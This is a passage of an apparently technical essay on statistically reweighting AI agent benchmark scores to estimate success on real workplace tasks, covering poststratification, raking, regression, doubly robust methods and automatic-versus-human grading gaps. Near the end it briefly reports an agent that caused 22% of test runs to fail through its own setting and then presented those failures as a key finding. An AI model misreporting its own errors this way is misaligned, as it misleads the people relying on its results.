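This approach requires stronger assumptions. Eighteen ratings with six levels each have about 100 trillion possible combinations, so the analyst can't compute a success rate for each one and has to rely on the statistical model to estimate the missing rates. The ratings must also capture everything that affects success and differs between the two sets of tasks, including how much practice the agent has had on each kind of task. A rating of 3 must mean the same for a short exam question as for a week-long project.

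*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to jobs, using its own list of 18 capabilities. It compares an agent's capability to a high jumper's. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of past jumps, because the 85% depends on how high the bar was.

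Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that having a language model rate the tasks used to test language models may seem circular. They reply that the model only applies rubrics written by human experts, and that its ratings agree with those of human raters. This agreement shows that the model follows the rubrics, but not that the rubrics measure what is hard for an AI. The levels reflect roughly how many people could meet each demand, and an AI might find a level 4 memory task trivial and a level 2 spatial task impossible. Analysts can check for this by testing whether success falls as each rating rises.

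The target mix is harder to rate. Most workplaces have no collection of written tasks for a model to rate, and Prunty and colleagues judged it impractical to have employees rate the demands of individual tasks. They instead asked 410 employees in six fields how important each capability was to their work. These ratings don't measure what level of each capability the work requires. Two jobs might both depend heavily on understanding other people, one at level 1 and the other at level 4. An agent at level 2 would get the same score for both, although it would probably succeed in the first and fail in the second.

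The employees' answers were also similar across activities, which Prunty and colleagues describe as a shared cognitive core. Nearly identical weights produce nearly identical estimates, so importance ratings do little to distinguish one task mix from another. Prunty and colleagues present their scores as a way to choose what to pilot, which is reasonable, but estimating a success rate requires demand ratings for a sample of real target tasks. Rating Mertens and colleagues' examples would be a good test of the whole approach. If it works, the gap between legal and repair work should disappear among examples with the same ratings.

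### Errors in human time

Length remains useful for software and research tasks, but it is hard to measure. METR (2026) estimated in March that 80% of individual attempts by its human testers take a time within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length. When nobody had completed a task, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates fall within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on these estimates. The share may grow, since Newsroom America reports that METR's November update added tasks with estimated times far longer than those in the original collection.

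Random errors weaken the correction even when the same errors affect both sets of tasks. Suppose every task takes either one hour or four, and an agent completes 50% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones. Short tasks make up 80% of the benchmark and 20% of the target. In both sets, one task in five has the wrong recorded length.

| | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Benchmark average | 44% |
| Reweighted estimate, using recorded lengths | 39% |
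| True success rate on the target | 26% |

With correct lengths, reweighting would give exactly 26%. With the errors, it corrects only about a quarter of the difference. The benchmark has so many short tasks that the mislabeled ones make up half of the tasks recorded as long, while nearly all the target tasks recorded as long really are long. Researchers who rebuilt ImageNet, a well-known image recognition test, ran into the same problem.

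For the same reason, the longest recorded times in a collection are probably too long. METR roughly estimates that removing the noise would lower the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

Errors in the human times affect horizon estimates more when they all point in the same direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. Random uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, because multiplying all the human times by the same number changes every model's horizon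 by the same factor.

Reweighting is also unaffected if benchmark and target times are wrong by the same factor, since the tasks still match. An error in only one of them distorts the estimate, as with the office whose staff record shorter times than METR's testers would. If an agent with a one-hour horizon completes a third of the target's two-hour tasks, recorded times that are too short by a factor of 2.3 would raise the estimated success rate to 53%. On Mertens and colleagues' much flatter curve, the same error would change the estimate by only about two percentage points.

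Benchmarks measure time in different ways. METR times people who are new to a task, while the times for SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of GitHub problems, are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code. The treatment of failed human attempts also varies. For OSWorld, METR divided the human times by people's 72% success rate, which raised every task's time by 38%. It doesn't do this for its own tasks, because many people failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. ErnestScribbler found that counting those failures would raise the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

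Another possible bias is that METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. Hard tasks would then look shorter relative to easy ones than they are, and no single conversion factor could correct that. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

An analyst can avoid most of the systematic error by having the same group of people time a sample of tasks from both sets. Averaging several people's times for each task reduces the random error. METR estimates that a single person's time is typically off by a factor of about 2.2, and the geometric mean of four people's times by about 1.5.

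## Computing the reweighted estimate

Once an analyst has chosen which features to adjust for, most of the remaining work is arithmetic. The example below uses invented figures for an AI laboratory that wants to know how much of its working time goes to tasks an agent could complete acceptably. Testers ran the agent once on each of 200 benchmark tasks, and a staff survey measured how the laboratory divides its time.

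### A worked example

| Stratum | Benchmark tasks | Successes | Success rate | Share of benchmark | Share of laboratory's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 140 | 112 | 80% | 70% | 35% |
| Running experiments | 40 | 24 | 60% | 20% | 30% |
| Research judgment | 20 | 4 | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Coordination | 0 | none | unknown | 0% | 10% |

The raw mean is 140 successes out of 200, or 70%. To reweight it, the analyst multiplies each success rate by the stratum's share of the laboratory's time:

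0.35 × 80 + 0.30 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 28 + 18 + 5 = 51

This sum leaves out coordination, which the benchmark doesn't test. The three tested strata take up 90% of the laboratory's time, so the agent's success rate on that part of the work is 51 / 0.9 = 56.7%. Coordination takes up the other 10%, and the agent's success rate on it could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the rate for the whole laboratory is between 51% and 61%. An analyst who reports 56.7% for the whole laboratory assumes that the agent's success rate on coordination is also 56.7%.

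This calculation is poststratification, and it relies on the same assumptions as the transport formula. It also ignores task length within each stratum, although the laboratory's shares are based on hours. If success falls with length, the analyst should also divide the strata by length.

Weighting each benchmark task individually gives the same answer. A task's weight is its stratum's share of the covered work divided by the stratum's share of the benchmark. Software is 0.35 / 0.9 = 38.9% of the covered work and 70% of the benchmark, so each software task gets a weight of 0.56. Experiment tasks get 33.3 / 20 = 1.67 and judgment tasks get 27.8 / 10 = 2.78, so one judgment task counts as much as five software tasks.

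Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends heavily on a few tasks. The effective sample size measures the loss:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 200² / (140 × 0.56² + 40 × 1.67² + 20 × 2.78²) ≈ 130

The 200 weighted tasks are about as informative as 130 equally weighted ones. The mean squared weight here is 200 / 130, or about 1.54. Lin and colleagues also use the mean squared weight to measure overlap between two sets of texts.

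For the standard error, let Wₛ be a stratum's share of the covered work, pₛ the agent's success rate and nₛ the number of tasks. The variance of the estimate is

Σ Wₛ² pₛ(1 − pₛ) / nₛ

With the benchmark's own shares in place of Wₛ, the variance is 0.00088, so the standard error is 3.0 percentage points. With the laboratory's shares, the three strata contribute 0.00017, 0.00067 and 0.00062, for a total of 0.00146 and a standard error of 3.8 points. This is slightly higher than the 3.7 points expected from the effective sample size alone, because the reweighting puts more weight on experiment tasks, whose results vary most.

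An approximate 95% interval for the covered work is 49% to 64%. For the whole laboratory, the analyst can combine the lower end of the interval around 51% with the upper end of the interval around 61%, which gives a range of 44% to 68%.

These variances also show which tasks to add. Software tasks make up 70% of the benchmark but contribute only 12% of the variance. Adding 20 judgment tasks would cut the standard error from 3.8 points to 3.4, while adding 20 software tasks would leave it at 3.8.

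### Related tasks and repeated runs

The standard error of 3.8 points is correct only if the 200 tasks are unrelated. Benchmarks often contain families of similar tasks, such as five bugs in the same program, and an agent that fixes one is likely to fix the others. If every family has m tasks and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With families of five and a correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2. The standard error rises to 5.7 points and the effective sample size falls from 130 to 59.

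Real families vary in size, so an analyst would normally use a bootstrap, which draws whole families at random, with replacement, from each stratum, recomputes the estimate, and repeats the process a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the results estimates the standard error. This estimate will be rough for research judgment, because its 20 tasks form only four families of five.

Repeated runs of the same task can be even more misleading. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, divide the variance of an average success rate into two parts:

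(τ² + q / N) / M

M is the number of tasks, N is the number of runs per task, and τ² is the variance of the agent's true success rates across tasks. If p is the agent's true success rate on a task, the variance of a single run is p(1 − p), and q is the average of this variance across tasks. Increasing N shrinks only the term containing q.

Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, while the correct calculation gave 7.3. For tasks like these, the formula gives a standard error of 11.2 points with one run per task and 6.5 with unlimited runs. Running 20 more tasks 20 times each would lower the standard error to 4.8 points.

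In the laboratory example, suppose the 20 judgment results had come from four tasks run five times each. If the agent always gets the same result on a given task, there are only four independent results, and the standard error of the 20% success rate is 20 points instead of 9. Milletarì and Kundu also note that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

### Raking to separate totals

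Poststratification on several features requires the target share of every combination of them. An analyst often knows only separate totals, for example that 40% of the work is software and that half of all work consists of long tasks. Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, finds weights that match all the totals at once. It takes one feature at a time and updates each weight:

new weight = old weight × (target share of the task's category) / (current weighted share of that category)

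In *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys*, Soler describes a sample of American blood donors that is 53% men, although the true figure is 46%. The first update multiplies every man's weight by 46 / 53, or 0.87. This shifts the sample's racial mix, and correcting that shifts the balance of men and women again. Soler therefore repeated the cycle until every share was within 0.2% of its target.

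Raking reproduces the target's separate totals but keeps the way features combine in the sample, which may differ from how they combine in the target. Here is a second invented benchmark, for a laboratory that does its research mainly in long tasks and its software work mainly in short ones.

| Kind of task | Share of benchmark | Agent's success | Share after raking | True share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
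| Short software | 50% | 90% | 15.9% | 35% |
| Long software | 20% | 60% | 24.1% | 5% |
| Short research | 25% | 70% | 34.1% | 15% |
| Long research | 5% | 20% | 25.9% | 45% |

The raked shares and the true shares have the same totals, 40% software and 50% long tasks. The raw mean is 75.5%, the raked estimate is 57.8%, and the correct answer is 54.0%. The remaining 3.8-point error is the 19.1-point error in each cell's share multiplied by a 20-point interaction. The interaction is 20 points because long tasks lower success by 30 points in software and by 50 in research. If length had the same effect in both domains, raking would give the correct answer.

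Raking is therefore a good choice when the features affect success roughly independently of each other. When they don't, finding the joint shares is worth the effort.

A study of the UK Civil Service shows how much the choice of totals can affect a single observation. In *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate how much of the work described in 283,484 job advertisements AI could do. Frequently advertised jobs are not a random sample of all jobs in the service, so they raked the advertisements to the official totals for department, grade and profession. They used the number of posts in each advertisement as its starting weight and stopped when no weight changed by more than one part in a million.

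Under the first method, one advertisement for a single human resources post represented 1.449 full-time jobs. When Ledingham and colleagues instead matched the official count for each combination of department, grade and profession, the same advertisement represented 1.029. Both sets of weights agree with official statistics, but the advertisement has 41% more influence on the result under the first method.

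Even perfect weights correct little if the features they are based on don't predict the outcome. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0% of the variance in how much of each task AI could do, while differences between tasks within the same job explained 65.3%. Raking agent results to official totals for profession and grade would therefore probably leave most of the important differences uncorrected.

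### Regression for thin strata

Dividing tasks by several features soon leaves most strata with few tasks or none. *Poststratification*, a guide for users of the statistical programming language Stan, gives the example of a poll that records four age groups, two sexes, five income groups and 50 states. These make 2,000 combinations, but a regression can predict an answer for each of them with only 61 coefficients, one for each category.

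Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) combines such a regression with population shares. Gelman and Little (1997), in *Postratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression*, applied this approach to US pre-election polls, and it has since become popular with pollsters. For benchmark results, a suitable regression would be

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + aₖ + bₛ + cₖₛ − (β + dₛ) log₂(t) + fⱼ

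where p is the chance that agent k completes a task from family j in stratum s that takes a person time t. The term aₖ is the agent's general ability, bₛ is how easy the stratum is for agents in general, and cₖₛ is this agent's particular strength or weakness in it. β is the average effect of doubling a task's length, dₛ is the stratum's departure from that average, and fⱼ is how easy the family is.

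The model is multilevel because it treats all the bₛ as draws from a bell curve centred on zero, whose width it estimates from the data, and does the same for cₖₛ, dₛ and fⱼ. If strata with many tasks are similar, the estimated width is small and the model pulls its estimates for strata with few tasks strongly towards the rest. If strata with many tasks differ, the model keeps those estimates closer to each stratum's own results. Data from older agents on the same tasks also help, since they show which strata and families are easy.

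The analyst then averages the predictions with the target's shares:

θₖ = Σₛ Σₜ Wₛₜ pₖₛₜ

where Wₛₜ is the share of the target in stratum s with length t. The regression doesn't remove the need for joint shares.

A simpler calculation shows how the pull works. The model's estimate for a stratum is roughly

λ × (the stratum's own success rate) + (1 − λ) × (the rate predicted from the other strata)

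with λ = τ² / (τ² + SE²), where τ is now the typical gap between a stratum's true rate and its predicted rate, and SE is the standard error of its own rate. In the laboratory example, the agent's 20% success on research judgment has a standard error of 9 points. If τ is 10 points and the other strata predict 40%, λ is 0.56 and the estimate becomes 29%. The figure for the covered work rises from 56.7% to 59.1%.

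That change improves the estimate if the agent was unlucky on those 20 tasks, but makes it worse if agents really are much worse at research judgment than at everything else. We can't tell which is true from only three strata, because they give little information about how widely strata vary. The Stan guide warns that such models are hard to fit to a small number of groups without strong prior assumptions. MRP is most useful with dozens of strata, so plain poststratification is better for the laboratory example.

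MRP also produces an estimate for strata with no data. It would predict that the agent does about as well at coordination as in an average stratum, with a wide margin of error. That margin comes from the differences among the tested strata, so it is too narrow if coordination is a different kind of problem. The bounds of 51% and 61% don't depend on coordination being similar to the tested strata.

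The analyst should average the predictions over the distribution of fⱼ before applying the weights. Setting fⱼ to zero instead gives the agent's chance of success on a typical family, which differs from its average chance across families. For example, if success on a typical family is 20% and the log odds vary between families with a standard deviation of 2, the average success rate is about 30%, because the easy families raise the average more than the hard ones lower it.

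### Weights from a classifier

An analyst who has written descriptions of real target tasks can estimate weights without defining strata. The analyst trains a classifier to tell target tasks from benchmark tasks, then converts its predictions into density ratios. If P is the probability that the classifier gives to a benchmark task of belonging to the target, the task's weight is

w = P / (1 − P) × n / m

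where n is the number of benchmark tasks and m the number of target tasks. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) uses this method, with a logistic regression on the numerical summaries that a model makes of each recording, to correct a test set whose recordings differ from those the system meets in use.

If the stratum is the classifier's only input, this method reproduces the weights from the worked example. Suppose the laboratory supplies descriptions of 900 covered tasks, 350 of them software. The benchmark has 140 software tasks, so the odds that a software task comes from the target are 350 / 140 = 2.5. Multiplying by 200 / 900, the ratio of benchmark tasks to target tasks, gives a weight of 0.56. With full descriptions, the classifier can also pick up differences that nobody recorded as features.

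The classifier also picks up irrelevant differences. Benchmark instructions tend to be complete and tidy, and often mention a scoring program, while an employee's request might be two lines long. The classifier can therefore separate the two sets almost perfectly by style. The few benchmark tasks that are written like office requests then get very large weights, whether or not the work is similar. If five of 200 tasks have a weight of 20 and the rest have 0.5, those five account for half of the estimate, and the effective sample size is 19.

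Analysts often cap the weights to prevent this. Soler allows no weight above five times the average. In this example, a cap of 5 raises the effective sample size to 86 but reduces the five tasks' share from 51% to 20%. If those tasks do represent half of the target's work, the cap makes the estimate more stable but less accurate. A better first step is to read the tasks with the highest weights and check that they resemble the target in ways that could affect success. Rewriting both sets of descriptions in the same format before training the classifier should also help.

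### Predicting success directly

Another way to use descriptions of target tasks is to predict the agent's success on each of them. The analyst fits an outcome model μ to the benchmark results, applies it to the target tasks, and averages the predictions:

θ = (1/m) Σ μ(xⱼ)

The sum runs over the m target tasks, and xⱼ stands for the features of task j. METR's curve is an outcome model with task length as its only feature. An outcome model suits targets with rare combinations of features, because it doesn't have to give a few benchmark tasks very large weights. But it has to extrapolate to tasks unlike any in the benchmark. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) calls an outcome model alone fragile, because the estimate's bias is the model's average error over the target and nothing cancels it.

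Difficulty itself would be the most useful feature for predicting success. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark score as an average over a mix of difficulties and measures how far that mix is from the target mix. The distance depends on how many tasks would have to change difficulty for the two mixes to match, and by how much.

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) defines strata by difficulty. It rewrites test questions in different writing styles, and some of the rewrites fail, which can leave too many easy questions in the set. To correct for this, it sorts the original questions into ten groups by their average score across all the models tested, then restores each group's original share.

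This works because the target was the original questions, and models had already answered all of them. No agent has attempted the laboratory's own tasks, so the analyst would have to predict their difficulty from their descriptions, and the accuracy of those predictions would limit the accuracy of the estimate.

### Combining the two methods

A doubly robust estimator uses an outcome model for the main estimate and weights to correct its errors:

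θ = (1/m) Σ μ(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − μ(xᵢ))

The first sum runs over the target tasks and the second over the benchmark tasks, where yᵢ is 1 if the agent completed task i and 0 if it failed. The second sum measures the model's error on benchmark tasks that resemble the target.

Suppose that in the laboratory example an outcome model predicts 80% for software, 60% for experiments and 40% for research judgment. Its average prediction for the covered work is 62.2%, which is too high because the judgment figure should be 20%. Results on the 20 judgment tasks average 20 points below the predictions. With the correct weight of 2.78, the correction is −20 × 2.78 × 20 / 200, or −5.6 points, which brings the estimate back to 56.7%.

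If the predictions were right and the weights wrong, the errors in each stratum would average zero and so would the correction, so the estimate would again be 56.7%. If both are wrong, the estimator removes only part of the error. For example, with a weight of 1.5 for judgment tasks, the correction is 3 points and the estimate is 59.2%. The remaining error is the product of the prediction error and the weight error, so it is small if either one is small.

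In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) tested these methods on ratings of chatbot replies. In one test, users had been asked to discuss controversial topics in the source conversations, while the target conversations had no set topic. They used GPT-5 instead of people to rate helpfulness from 1 to 100, so that they would know the true average. They compared the replies using summaries of the text, each made up of 15 numbers.

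| Method | Average error, in rating points | How often the 95% interval contained the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Unweighted average | 1.3 | 0% |
| Weights alone | 25.5 | 0% |
| Outcome model alone | 0.8 | 2% |
| Doubly robust, standard weights | 0.7 | 82% |
| Doubly robust, weights fitted directly | 0.5 | 93% |

Weighting alone made the estimate about 20 times worse than doing nothing, probably in part because Guerdan and colleagues divided the weighted ratings by the number of replies instead of the sum of the weights. Dividing by the number of replies makes the estimate too low when the estimated weights are too small overall, even if every reply has the same rating. An analyst who uses weights alone should always divide by their sum.

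The last row of the table avoids estimating a ratio of two probabilities, which can be very unstable for text. It chooses the weights that minimise

(average squared weight in the source) − 2 × (average weight in the target)

With unlimited data, solving this problem gives the true density ratio. The advantage was larger in a second test with human ratings, where the intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 32% for the standard weights.

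These tests had hundreds of conversations with many ratings each. A benchmark with 200 tasks provides far less data for fitting both models, so the method is unlikely to work as well on agent results with 15 features. Guerdan and colleagues also fitted the models on one part of the data and applied them to another, in rotation, so that no item was used to predict its own result. For benchmarks, the analyst should keep all tasks from the same family in the same part. Otherwise, the outcome model will be fitted on near-copies of the tasks used to correct its predictions.

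Double robustness protects against a badly fitted model or bad weights, but not against a feature that is missing from both. The choice of features therefore matters more than the choice of estimator. For a handful of strata with known shares, plain poststratification is enough, and anyone can check it by hand.

### The data an analyst needs

All of these methods need most of the same data:

- The result of every run on every task, with the agent's version, tools and budget. Totals for each stratum are enough for the point estimate in the worked example, but not for its standard error if tasks are related.
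- Labels that come from the same procedure for benchmark and target tasks, with a measurement of how often two labellers agree.
- The target's share of each stratum, ideally for combinations of features, with the size and date of the survey behind it.
- An identifier for each task's family, so that the analyst can treat related tasks as a group.

For programming agents, *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (2026) recommends using the same software to classify the benchmark's prompts and the users' prompts, then comparing the two sets one component at a time. This reveals kinds of task that are common among the users' prompts but missing from the benchmark.

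Labellers often disagree on a substantial share of tasks. Ledingham and colleagues had two language models sort 1,720 Civil Service tasks into nine categories of work and an "other" category. The models agreed on 78% of the tasks, with a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were between similar categories, such as analysis and assurance.

Confusing two similar categories doesn't affect the estimate if agents do equally well in both. Running experiments and research judgment are also similar, but agents do worse at research judgment. If a fifth of the hours that the laboratory counts as running experiments were really research judgment, the estimate for the covered work would fall by 2.7 points. Two language models can agree on a wrong label, so people should check a sample of the labels.

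Labellers also have to divide work into tasks of the same size. Across 200 Civil Service advertisements, a language model found an average of 12 tasks in each and a human reviewer found 8. Counting each task equally would give more weight to whichever kind of work the labeller splits most finely, but weighting by hours avoids this.

### Why published averages are not enough

Suppose the testers in the laboratory example had published only the 70% average and the number of tasks in each stratum. The success rate on the covered work would be 39% if all 140 successes were software tasks, and 83% if the agent had completed every experiment and judgment task and 80 of the software tasks. The published average is compatible with any rate between these two.

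Gains from one model to the next also vary by stratum. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra reinforcement learning on five kinds of business task. Its success rate rose by 14.5 points in banking support but only 3.9 in retail, so the average gain of about 9 points understates the improvement in banking support and overstates it in retail.

An average over single attempts also can't show how often an agent succeeds within several tries. Milletarì and Kundu give an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. If an agent had a 35% chance on every task, it would succeed at least once in five tries on 88% of them. For the agent in the example, the figure is 75%, because so many of its tasks are hard. The analyst has to calculate the chance of success within several tries for each task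 before applying the weights.

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) uses published scores to evaluate models for 38 areas of banking. Hudson assigned 452 benchmarks to the 41 work activities in O\*NET and combined these into profiles for each area. Raw scores on different benchmarks aren't comparable, so Hudson used Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each benchmark is treated as a series of matches between models, and the model with the higher score wins each match.

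The result is a ranking of models for each activity, which can help a bank draw up a shortlist. It doesn't show what share of the bank's work a model would complete, because ratings record which model won and not how many tasks each one finished. Each benchmark's influence depends on how well it separates the top models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are, but not on how much banking work it represents. One benchmark can count towards several activities. Physical and managerial activities have no benchmarks.

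### Carrying uncertainty in the weights into the result

The standard error of 3.8 points treats the laboratory's time shares as exact, although they come from a survey. If the survey is worth m independent answers about the covered work, it adds

(1/m) × [Σ Wₛ pₛ² − (Σ Wₛ pₛ)²]

to the variance. The bracket is the variance of success rates between strata, so errors in the shares matter most when the strata are very different. In the laboratory example it is 0.059.

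The staff survey samples 100 people at 50 random moments each, but one person's answers are correlated, so the survey is only as informative as about 460 independent answers, of which about 415 concern the covered work. Uncertainty from the survey raises the estimate's standard error from 3.8 points to 4.0. A survey equivalent to only 50 independent answers would raise it to 5.3. Beyond a certain point, money is better spent on more benchmark tasks than on a larger survey.

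For more complicated estimates, simulation is easier than a formula. The Stan guide draws thousands of plausible sets of success rates from a fitted model and computes the weighted average for each, keeping the population shares fixed. An analyst can also draw a plausible set of shares each time. The middle 95% of the resulting averages is an interval that includes uncertainty about both the success rates and the shares.

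For a stratum with no data, the analyst can run the simulation twice, once with a success rate of 0% and once with 100%, and report the range from the lower end of the first interval to the upper end of the second. With the larger survey and task families of five, the estimate for the whole laboratory runs from about 41% to 71%, which just includes the raw mean of 70%.

Simulation can account for sampling error, but not for disagreement about which tasks to measure. For economists, Ledingham and colleagues estimated the average share of a task that AI could do as 0.39 using tasks from Civil Service advertisements, 0.53 using O\*NET's task list, and 0.61 using the list in an international classification of occupations. A larger survey would not remove these differences, because the figures describe different sets of tasks.

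The rule for estimating hours can also change the estimate. Ledingham and colleagues assumed that advertisements list the most time-consuming duties first, and gave each duty three quarters of the weight of the one before. For the human resources post, this gave an average of 0.444, compared with 0.433 under equal weights and 0.493 if the weight were halved at each step. An analyst should compute the estimate under each defensible rule and report the results side by side, since averaging them would hide why they differ.

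## What happens when developers train on the kinds of task that are tested

The standard error of a reweighted estimate reflects chance variation in which tasks testers picked, but not the possibility that tested tasks are systematically easier for the agent than untested tasks in the same stratum. Developers' training choices make such a difference likely, because the tasks that benchmark builders find easiest to score are also the easiest to train on.

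Developers train on the kinds of task that benchmarks test mainly because they use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program decides which of the agent's attempts to reward. Both this method and automatically scored benchmarks need a program that can tell success from failure. A METR researcher pointed out in January 2026 that developers can use anything a computer can grade as a training exercise. It is therefore hard to build a gradable benchmark that doesn't overstate real-world performance, because it would have to be more realistic than the laboratories' own training exercises.

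### A gap inside the stratum

Suppose an agent completes 80% of the gradable tasks in a stratum but only 40% of the rest, and the rest make up 60% of that stratum in the target. The agent's true success rate there is

0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%

If every benchmark task in the stratum is gradable, the benchmark gives 80%. Changing the stratum's weight only changes how much the error in this figure affects the final estimate. If the stratum is half of the target, the final estimate is 12 points too high. Dividing the stratum into gradable and ungradable tasks doesn't help, because the benchmark has no results for the ungradable ones.

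The gap also distorts measurements of progress. If the agent's predecessor completed 60% of the gradable tasks and 35% of the rest, its success rate in the target stratum was 45%. The benchmark shows a gain of 20 points, but the success rate in the target stratum rose by only 11.

Estimates of how much time an agent saves are distorted more, because work that is hard to grade is also slow to check. The earlier formula for the speed-up from delegating is 1 / (c + 1 − p), where c is the fraction of the usual time that checking takes and p is the fraction of tasks the agent completes. If checking takes 5% of the usual time for gradable tasks, an agent that completes 80% of them makes that work four times faster. If checking takes 40% for the rest, an agent that completes 40% of them saves no time. With 40% of the hours in the first group and 60% in the second, the whole stratum goes 1.4 times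 faster, whereas an analyst with only the benchmark's results would have predicted a fourfold speed-up.

An agent may also have seen the benchmark's own tasks in training. METR took 46 task families from its largest task collection, and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, matched 35 of them to families in the collection's documentation. Of those 35, eleven have public tasks and solutions, and another ten have public tasks but no public solutions. Witkin concludes that memorised answers probably raised scores on some tasks more than others. Public solutions make this possible but don't show that it happened. METR has since replaced part of the collection. Testers could check for memorisation by comparing an agent's success on public and private tasks of the same kind and length.

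### The same code under two standards

The most direct evidence on automatic grading comes from studies that score the same work twice. METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had averaged 1.3 hours per task. The agent didn't see the tests those developers had written for their solutions, and its code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

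METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's submissions and judged that none could be merged into its project without substantial further work. Four had passed the tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of these four.

On METR's own tasks, the same model succeeds about half the time when the work takes a person an hour. Its 38% pass rate on slightly longer tasks is close to that, so the benchmark result carried over fairly well when success meant passing tests. It did not carry over when reviewers applied a project's full requirements, but that sample was only four passing submissions. If half of all passing submissions were good enough to merge, four in a row would still fall short about 6% of the time.

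METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the comparison with better judges and more code. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes), which came from five models and covered 95 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each one.

Reviewers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of these. METR divided every approval rate by 68%, so a model whose changes were approved 34% of the time would score 50%. After this adjustment, approval rates were on average 24 percentage points below the automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points, compared with 35 points below without it. The 24-point gap is more suitable for comparing agents' work with human work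 that has already been accepted, and the 35-point gap is closer to what a team would see if it sent agents' first attempts to these reviewers.

A gap of this size can outweigh sampling error. In the worked example of an AI laboratory, software was 38.9% of the covered work. If the laboratory's reviewers would accept 24 percentage points less of the software, the estimate for the covered work falls by 9.3 points, from 56.7% to 47.3%. That drop is more than twice the estimate's standard error.

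The analyst also could not measure the gap once and subtract it from every later score, because the gap differs between models. GPT-5 had 61 submissions that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse. Between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of passing submissions rose only from 60 to 63. Most of the improvement was in code quality, which the automatic score did not reflect.

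Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that developers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that also works. METR had maintainers review 31 failed submissions across 27 tasks, and they found valid work on only one task. With a sample this small, the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%, and other benchmarks have had less checking than SWE-bench Verified.

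Neither study shows that training caused the gap. Both applied different standards to the same code, so they measure how much the tests leave out. An agent that had never trained against tests might also write code that works but has no documentation. The agents had a single attempt, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the 2026 study is more than a year old.

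### An employer's own tasks

Epoch AI has tested agents on tasks from its own work, judging them by the standard it applies to employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task.

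*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

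An analyst can't use the 65% as a success rate, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every submission. Suppose a task has ten essential criteria and an agent meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65% per criterion, it completes the whole task about 1% of the time, and at 95%, about 60% of the time. Real criteria are not independent, but the example shows how an agent's checklist score can rise steadily for a long time before an employer can hand the task over to it.

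*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. The gap may arise because the index and the office contain different mixes of tasks, as with agents A and B, in which case reweighting the index could recover it. Alternatively, Fable 5.2 may be better at the ungraded part of each kind of work, which reweighting could not capture. A handful of tasks from one employer is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

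These results fit the idea that agents are best at tasks that developers can grade, but open-ended tasks may also be harder for reasons unrelated to training. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, so the average on the remaining tasks understates how much of the original list agents can do.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

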